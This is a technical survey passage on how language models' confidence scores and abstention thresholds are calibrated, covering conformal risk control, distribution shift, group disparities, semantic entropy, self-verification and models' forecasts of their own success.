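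A system with a guaranteed error rate may still answer too few questions to be useful if its confidence score is poor. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, compared several scores on ARC Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions. With a 10% error limit, the small language model Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the questions when the score came from the probability of its chosen option, but only 5% when it came from a simple classifier trained to predict correctness.

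### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use a simpler calculation that gives a different guarantee. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on held-out example $i$ when the threshold is $\lambda$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method chooses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on the average loss. The extra 1 stands for the next request and assumes the worst possible loss on it. With 999 held-out examples and a limit of 5%, for instance, the threshold may let through at most 49 errors.

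The proof assumes that the held-out examples and the next request are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The next request is then equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is their average loss. The proof also assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any example.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the resulting guarantee is an average over the held-out data and the next request. It can hold even if one company's threshold is too low because its sample was unusually easy, as long as thresholds set from other samples would be stricter than necessary. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method instead limits the probability of setting the threshold too low.

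The condition on the loss is a problem for selective prediction. Suppose the loss is 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the threshold can never add wrong answers, so the method works, but it limits wrong answers as a share of all requests. If that share is 5% and the system answers half the requests, 10% of its answers are wrong. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, can rise with the threshold. If one of ten answers is wrong and a higher threshold removes a right one, the risk rises from 10% to about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can exceed the limit by a very wide margin when the loss can rise with the threshold.

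Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to selective risk. The error rate among answered requests is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{answered and wrong}\} - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{answered}\}\big] \le 0$$

With a 10% limit, each wrong answer adds 0.9 to the total and each right answer subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers offset one wrong one. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same condition for question answering. Because the total can rise or fall as the threshold moves, Angelopoulos adds a safety margin based on how much the result would change if one held-out example were removed.

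In a test with 1,000 held-out ImageNet images and a target of 90% accuracy, the margin was only 0.006. Including it raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above. A method that limits the probability of a bad threshold was much more conservative and gave answers for fewer images. Angelopoulos estimates the margin by repeatedly resampling the held-out data, and has not proved that this estimate is always large enough.

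Researchers now apply these methods to language models, with guarantees that can sound more alike than they are. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the methods limit different quantities, so they can't be ranked simply by strength. An earlier technique, Conformal Language Modeling, produces a set of responses that probably includes an acceptable one, but someone still has to find it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets thresholds for parts of long texts, so a model can replace doubtful details with vaguer statements. Over 500 runs on each dataset, the measured risk was close to the target, with some variation because the samples were small.

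### When the requests change

All these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the held-out ones. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues studied a case where this assumption fails. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on questions drawn half from the familiar dataset and half from one it had not seen, such as a set of questions about news articles or trivia.

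When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.6 that looked safe on familiar questions would have let through far more errors on unfamiliar ones. Confidence was generally lower for unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy.

Rejecting every unfamiliar question would have thrown away many correct answers, because the model still got 40% to 50% right on most of the new datasets. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second program to predict the model's errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it partly on questions from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one in the test.

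| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Trained error predictor | 56% | 29% |
| Oracle | 75% | 67% |

The error predictor helped but was still far from the oracle. It had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from a single source. The model's own probabilities ranked questions reasonably well within each source, but the same probability corresponded to different levels of accuracy in different sources.

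BERT is far weaker than current systems, so its error rates are only of historical interest. But thresholds for newer models can fail for the same reason, and the operator may cause the change. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, then switched to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among its answers rose from 7% to 20%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold with examples from the new prompt brought the error rate back to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Like a model's competence, the validity of a threshold therefore depends on how the model is run.

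A change in inputs can also make a threshold too strict. When Salem and colleagues set Llama-3.1-8B's threshold using MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark, the model answered only 29% of the ARC questions. With a threshold set using 500 ARC questions, it answered 70%. When only 25 ARC questions were used to set the threshold, the model could answer nothing, because even a perfect score on so few questions can't establish an error rate below 10%.

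*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but does not claim that the error rate will hold when inputs change. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a way to keep checking after deployment by calculating an upper bound on selective risk over a window of recent requests. This can reveal a problem that the original held-out data could not, but it requires knowing which recent answers were wrong, so someone has to keep reviewing a sample of them.

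### Groups hidden by the average

A system can meet its error limit overall while serving some people badly. Suppose the limit is 10% and the system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If 900 answers went to a common group and 45 of those were wrong, that group's error rate is 5%. The other 100 answers went to a rare group and include the remaining 55 errors, a rate of 55%.

Abstaining more often can hurt the rare group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of images and text in which models tend to pick up misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis.

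Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but results for the worst-served group varied. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On CelebA, a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell because the model was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident.

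Jones and colleagues explain this by how confidence is distributed among right and wrong answers. A threshold removes the least confident answers of both kinds, so no threshold can raise accuracy for a group in which the wrong answers are the confident ones. Suppose the model gets 40 answers right and 60 wrong for a group of 100 people. If the 50 least confident answers include 30 right and 20 wrong ones, abstaining on them leaves 10 right and 40 wrong, and accuracy falls from 40% to 20%.

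When Jones and colleagues trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in each group. But this method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to.

Salem and colleagues offer a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. They set a separate threshold for each group and for each broader category that contains it. The system first tries the threshold for the request's own group. If the request doesn't pass, or if the group has too few examples to support a threshold, it tries the next broader category. Each broader category's threshold is based only on the examples that the narrower groups left unanswered, because those are the kind of requests that reach it. The method divides the allowed probability of failure by the number of groups and categories so that the guarantee holds for all groups at once.

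They tested it on ARC, with questions grouped as easy, medium or hard, an error limit of 10% and an allowed failure probability of 5%. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split the questions, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them.

| Model | Coverage with one threshold | Trials over the limit | Coverage with group thresholds | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 11% | 48% | 0% |
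| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 9% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 9% | 8% | 3% |

The single threshold exceeded the limit more than the promised 5% of the time, even though the questions hadn't changed. Salem and colleagues call their method conformal risk control, but it uses a binomial bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's. Unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, it tries 100 thresholds without adjusting for the number of attempts, which may explain part of the excess. Random variation in the test halves, which had only about 600 questions each, probably explains some of the rest.

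The single threshold did worse when hard questions rose from a third to half of the test, with error rates exceeding the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%, so many of its failures were small. Using a simple separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the failure rates to 0% for Qwen and Llama and 11% for Gemma. Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by each model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

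Much of the improvement from the full method came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues adjusted a single threshold to give the same coverage, it protected the worst-served group about as well in five of six comparisons. In practice an operator wouldn't know what coverage to aim for, so the group method is still useful for finding a safe level. The group method needs a fairly accurate model. With it, Qwen and Gemma answered nothing on MMLU-Pro, where they had got more than 56% of questions wrong, and Llama's error rate in its worst group was still 1.4 points over the limit.

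The method protects only groups that the operator has defined and for which there are enough checked examples. It also limits errors but not abstentions, so a group whose questions the model often gets wrong will receive fewer answers than the others, and its members may have to wait for help from a person.

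## Confidence measured from the answer

Every threshold requires a confidence score. Five common methods compute this score after a model has produced an answer, and the resources they need differ widely.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Extra calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Combine the probabilities of its tokens | None |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage | None, or one if asked separately |
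| Probability of "True" | Ask whether the answer is true and read the probability of that word | One, for a single token |
| Agreement | Ask the question $n$ times and find the most common answer | $n-1$ |
| Semantic entropy | Ask the question $n$ times, group the answers by meaning and measure their spread | $n-1$, plus comparisons of meaning, often by a smaller model |

### The probability of an answer

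A language model gives each token a probability as it writes, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of these numbers. In practice, researchers add logarithms instead. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compares two versions for an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ to a question $q$:

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j \mid q, t_{<j}), \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}$$

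The sum favours short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25, while a ten-token answer with 0.8 per token has 0.11. The average ranks the ten-token answer higher. In a multiple-choice test, a softmax over the options' sums or averages gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

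*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that these probabilities reflect uncertainty about both the facts and the wording. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.3 to "France's capital Paris". All of the probability is on the same city, but no single answer gets more than 0.4.

A high probability can mislead too. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, point out that a model may give an answer a high probability because the evidence supports it, or because training happened to settle on one of several answers consistent with the data. To tell these cases apart, they fine-tuned several versions of a model on the same data. Their system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability any version assigns to it is above the highest any version assigns to an alternative.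 This requires extra training and access to the model's weights.

Reasoning models add another difficulty because they write out a long chain of steps first, and that text has largely determined the answer by the time they reach it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six related signals, including the probability at the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability counted in favour of correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Because the formula also included the other five signals, this doesn't prove that the probability alone would rank wrong answers above correct ones. The reversal did not occur in the 32-billion-parameter model.

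In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) compared token probability with stated confidence. In four models running without reasoning, token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, so developers often have to ask the model to state its confidence.

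### Stated percentages

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they mostly use a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer on this scale. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

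A threshold can't separate answers that all have a confidence of 100, so even at the strictest setting, a system using Gemini's ratings would answer 68% of the questions and get about 21% of those wrong. The ratings still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. These are well above Kumaran's figures, but the models and questions were different.

Dai and Wang suspect that a preference for certain number tokens causes part of the clustering. When they used a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept giving numbers near the top. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual one for every model they tested, though the gains were modest.

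Models may overstate their confidence less when they describe it in words than when they give a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of cases when it had to give a number, 27% when it could abstain and 14% when it described its confidence in words.

Models also rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated how likely each of four options was to be right. Only one could be, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 135% to 243% when the user had proposed the answer, and 198% to 315% when the conversation showed it as the model's own. A developer can therefore reduce, but not remove, the overconfidence by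 presenting the answer as someone else's.

Kumaran's main experiment suggests that stated confidence largely measures something other than correctness. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 AUROC on average. For the models without reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of the rating that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49).

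### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The system reads the probabilities of the next token and calculates

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

This avoids the clustering of stated percentages, because the score can take any value between 0 and 1. But it is useful only if it improves on the likelihood scores, which require no extra computation. Phalod tested this with five small models on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average likelihood and then verified it. The table shows the results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained the most.

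| Test | Confidence score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average likelihood | 0.369 | 0.362 | 1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.271 | 0.121 | 46% |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 0.235 | 0.148 | 33% |
| TruthfulQA | Average likelihood | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.3% |
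| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 0.375 | 0.257 | 12% |

On ARC-Challenge, verification cut the error at 80% coverage from 0.369 to 0.271. That is close to the best possible result for those answers, because Qwen-7B got 39.8% of the questions wrong and rejecting only wrong answers would still have left an error of about 0.25. Summed likelihood reached 0.235 without a second call, which was possible only because it also chose different options, evidently more of them right. Verification was better at finding the most reliable answers, with lower error at 50% coverage and more answers within a 10% error limit. A system might do better by choosing answers with summed likelihood and then verifying them, but Phalod's verification scores apply only to answers chosen by average likelihood.

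On TruthfulQA, verification helped Qwen-7B only a little, and summed likelihood beat verification on every measure. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

Results for the other models were mixed. Verification helped Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B considerably on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, rewording the verification prompt lowered Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.55. TinyLlama's AUROC there was 0.36, meaning it tended to give wrong answers more confidence than right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B also did worse with verification, but it answered only 28% of the ARC questions correctly, barely better than guessing. The test scored options directly without letting the model reason first, which may not have suited this model. All these models are small, but much stronger ones can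 also do poorly, as GPT-5.2-Codex did when it reviewed its own software work.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Self-consistency is a technique that asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. The share of answers that agree serves as a confidence score. The reasoning, as *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes it, is that if a model can find the right answer, independent attempts should converge on it, while wrong answers should be more scattered.

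Counting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two sentences can say the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers that share a meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program trained for this purpose. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

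$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers ten times when the Eiffel Tower opened. Six answers say 1889 in various wordings, three say 1887, when construction began, and one says 1900. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they all had different ones. A program that compared only the wording might treat all ten as different and report the maximum. Unlike simple agreement, semantic entropy also depends on how much the less common answers differ from each other. If the four answers other than 1889 each gave a different year, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

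Another version weights each answer by its probability instead of counting it once. Farquhar and colleagues found that plain counting works about as well, so the method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording and 0.70 for the probability of "True". The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old. The probability of "True" seemed to work better as models got larger, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

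A long text contains many claims, so two versions of it will rarely mean exactly the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore extracted 150 separate claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer every question three more times, and scored each claim by the entropy of those answers. Checking one paragraph this way can take dozens of calls to a model.

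The grouping can also separate answers that agree. If two of the six correct answers about the Eiffel Tower were "May 1889", the program would put them in a separate group, because "May 1889" implies "1889" but not the reverse. The entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.28 although the model was no less sure of the year. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which the method flagged a correct answer because some samples gave a full date and others only the year. Questions with many right answers, such as a request to name a French river, can also produce high entropy even when the model makes no error.

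### When every answer repeats the same mistake

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. It can't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time, since ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all made the same mistake. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied between samples but 0.46 when they were consistent. The AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and that of the probability of "True" fell from 0.76 to 0.63. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but no fewer consistent ones, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

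Such mistakes are often specific to one model. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Comparing answers with a second model may therefore reveal errors that sampling the first model again would not.

Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them 12 and two of them 15, this probability is

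$$\frac{3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1}{5 \times 4} = 0.4$$

Turning reasoning on raised it in all ten comparisons, across two sizes of Qwen3 and five benchmarks. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

With reasoning on, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell from 37% to 14%. A user would therefore see far fewer wrong answers, but the level of agreement among samples would give less warning of them than before. Althoubi also tried giving more confident samples a larger vote, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a simple majority vote.

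### Seven ratings instead of one

A model can rate more than its confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks in areas such as coding, science and translation. After each answer, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10:

- effort, understanding, ability and confidence, which concern how well it could do the task
- pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals, which come from psychological research on emotion

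The researchers treated these numbers only as possible predictors of failure and did not claim that a model experiences effort or pleasure. Asking for all seven numbers takes at most one extra call.

Effort and ability were generally the best predictors, and a high effort rating indicated a likely failure. The best rating for each model beat confidence by about 7 to 10 AUROC points on average. This somewhat overstates the ratings' advantage, because it compares confidence with whichever rating turned out best. But effort also added more information than any other rating when the researchers combined it with confidence, and it remained useful after they accounted for question and answer length. Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence. The three emotional ratings added almost nothing on their own.

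Effort ratings usually predicted failure best on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings did better on fact recall. This makes sense, since recalling a wrong date takes no more work than recalling the right one. Failures were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks. The main results pool many tasks, however, so a rating can do well partly by identifying difficult types of task, even if it is worse at identifying which questions a model will get wrong.

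Averaging the seven ratings predicted failure less well than confidence alone. Programs that learned to weight the ratings did better, by an average of 3 to 17 AUROC points, but they needed examples with known outcomes.

### Which signals carry over to new tasks

Weights learned for combining confidence signals on one kind of task may not work on another. Althoubi used MATH-500 to fit a combination of six signals, including agreement, answer length and token probability, then applied it to four other benchmarks. It did no better there than agreement alone, the strongest single signal.

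Agreement lost some accuracy on the new benchmarks. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.81. The format may explain part of the drop, since two of the new benchmarks were multiple-choice and no signal can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates the best possible score for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on a difficult four-option science test. If it knew 18% of the answers and guessed the others, just over half its correct answers were lucky guesses, and even a perfect signal would have an AUROC of only 0.73. Agreement's AUROC of 0.61 for this model is still poor, but not as poor as a comparison with results from open-ended questions would suggest.

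Answer length was the signal that transferred least well between types of test. In open-ended mathematics, where harder problems lead to longer answers, short answers were much more likely to be right, and the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. In multiple-choice tests, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The entropy of the answer's tokens was also unreliable, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks for a single model. Entropy across the sampled answers was much steadier, with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for each of the eight models.

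There is less direct evidence on how self-verification and self-ratings transfer across tasks. Phalod's results suggest that success with verification on one test poorly predicts success on another, while effort looks like the best default rating when the type of task is unknown. Agreement among repeated answers, measured by meaning where wording varies, has the best record across tasks of the signals tested so far. However, it takes several times as much computation as a single answer and misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

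A signal that still ranks answers well may need a new threshold when the model or the type of question changes. A formula that Althoubi fitted on Gemma models usually ranked right answers above wrong ones when applied to Olmo models, but its average calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a formula fitted on Olmo itself. Kamath and colleagues had found a similar problem when the questions changed instead of the model. An operator can reasonably try agreement first on a new kind of task, but still needs checked examples from that task to decide how much agreement is enough.

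## Predicting success before answering

Confidence scores that depend on an answer are available only after the model has done the work. With a forecast made beforehand, a developer can avoid that work by sending the task to a person or a stronger model. A forecast can also help prevent attempts that would do damage if they failed, such as a change to a live database. The developer can ask the model for a forecast in words, or try to derive one from the numbers the network computes while it processes the question.

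Because sampling is random, even a perfect forecaster can't foresee every outcome. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 50% chance on each of another 50. Predictions based on each task's exact success rate would still have an AUROC of only about 0.74, because nothing known in advance shows which attempts within each group will succeed. Checking the finished answer can do better, since it may reveal a mistake.

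### The probability that "I know"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied P(IK), short for "I know", which is a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question.

The researchers considered having the model state its confidence in words, in steps of ten percentage points. They hoped a few examples in the prompt would make this work well on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains. They instead added a second output to the network that gives a probability of success alongside the usual next-token probabilities.

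To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", which pushed the forecast towards 67%. The table shows the AUROC for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. A question counts as known if the model got it right in more than half the samples.

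| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing stories | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A forecaster trained only on trivia was better than chance on every other task, but usually much worse than one trained on similar tasks. Its probabilities were also unreliable on those other tasks. On stories, its forecasts were uniformly low, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have rejected nearly everything.

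The model's forecasts changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model forecast an 18% chance of answering correctly. The forecast rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had included only questions without added text.

A forecast can score well without any self-knowledge if it reflects only how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size trained on different text. Model A's average forecast was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only model B got right. B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. Each model's forecasts therefore contained some information about that model, but the differences were only five to seven points.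 The forecasts may have mostly reflected difficulty that the two models shared.

### Asking for forecasts on coding tasks

Current chat models can estimate their chance of success as a percentage without special training. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They told each model not to solve the problem yet and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers turned reasoning off where a model had it, because the model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before forecasting.

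Every model overestimated its success rate. Most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance, but more capable models did not reliably make better forecasts. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and the ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve. Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

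### Nine contracts

Forecasts matter most when they change what a system does. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A correct submission earned \$1, a wrong one cost \$1, and declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. It could see all its earlier contracts and their outcomes, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

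Half the contracts were tasks that every model in the original group could solve, and half were tasks that none of them could. The researchers used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn \$4.50 per series.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses, accepting most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, but a model that declines the contracts with its lowest forecasts avoids more failures than successes even without getting better at ranking tasks. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts and made almost nothing, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After eight contracts, all the models still predicted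 success more than half the time on average.

The models' decisions mostly followed their forecasts, so these poor results did not come from contradictions between the two. With \$1 at stake either way, accepting makes money on average when the chance of success is above 50%. A model that believes it has an 80% chance therefore acts sensibly when it accepts, even if its real chance is 50%. For each level of winnings so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold in the forecast chance of success that separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

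They also worked out how much each model seemed to value money. When its forecast $p$ is exactly at the threshold, a rational agent with winnings $w$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where $u$ is the value it places on its winnings. Suppose a model with no winnings requires a 70% chance. If $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$, then $u(-1)$ is about −2.3, meaning that losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way. This helps explain why a small drop in their forecasts could lead them to decline many more contracts.

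Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence for rationality. Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives a function $u$ that rises with winnings, so the models could hardly have failed that part of the test. The models also wrote each forecast just before the decision, in the same reply, so the forecast may have influenced the decision. The result still suggests that better forecasts would lead to better decisions. But all the models succeeded or failed on the same tasks, so a model could have earned the full profit by judging how hard each task was for models in general, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

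### Forecasts during a task

A model might predict better once it has started work and seen what a task involves. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Some of the ten were versions of the same model with different reasoning settings. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

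The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose in the early steps because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. Later, their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Several improved again when they reflected on the submitted work. The table compares the three families across the first and third experiments.

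| Family | Overconfidence on single tasks | AUROC on single tasks | Changes during longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Lower in more capable models | Improving, from a low level | Sonnet models grew more overconfident; AUROC rose and then fell |
| OpenAI | No trend | No clear improvement | Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident; AUROC rose except in GPT-5.1 with reasoning on |
| Llama | No trend | No clear improvement | Not tested |

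Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, although the researchers had expected reasoning to help models notice problems and adjust. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, so the exact levels of overconfidence are out of date. However, the slightly later GPT-5.2-Codex was also overconfident.

### Letting models choose whether to answer

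The percentage a model states might be a poor guide to what it could predict, since its training text contains many examples of how people talk about confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided percentages by borrowing an idea from animal research, where animals can show uncertainty by opting out of a difficult trial. In the "delegate game", the prompt first shows the model a teammate's record on similar questions. The model then either answers a question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's right answers.

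Ackerman first tested 17 models on the questions without a teammate to see which ones they got right. The four question sets covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, with a multiple-choice set and a short-answer set for each topic. If a model can judge its own chances, it should mostly delegate the questions it got wrong.

Models can also decide when to delegate by relying on obvious features of a question, such as its length or topic. To account for such features, Ackerman calculated a partial correlation between the model's decisions to delegate and its earlier results, where 1 would mean perfect self-knowledge and 0 would mean none. Many models scored significantly above 0, and newer ones generally did better, but the highest score was 0.3. Some of the shortfall came from weak signals inside the models. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared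 delegation decisions with the model's uncertainty in the first test, and the best correlation was nearly 0.5.

One objection is that a model may not need to judge its own competence to delegate. If the possible replies are A, B, C, D or "delegate", a model with no strong preference among the letters might choose "delegate" because no letter outscores it. But models could also succeed in a version of the task where they only said whether they would answer or delegate.

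The models often relied on misleading clues when deciding what to delegate. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more on questions they were better at. Several models, for example, tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

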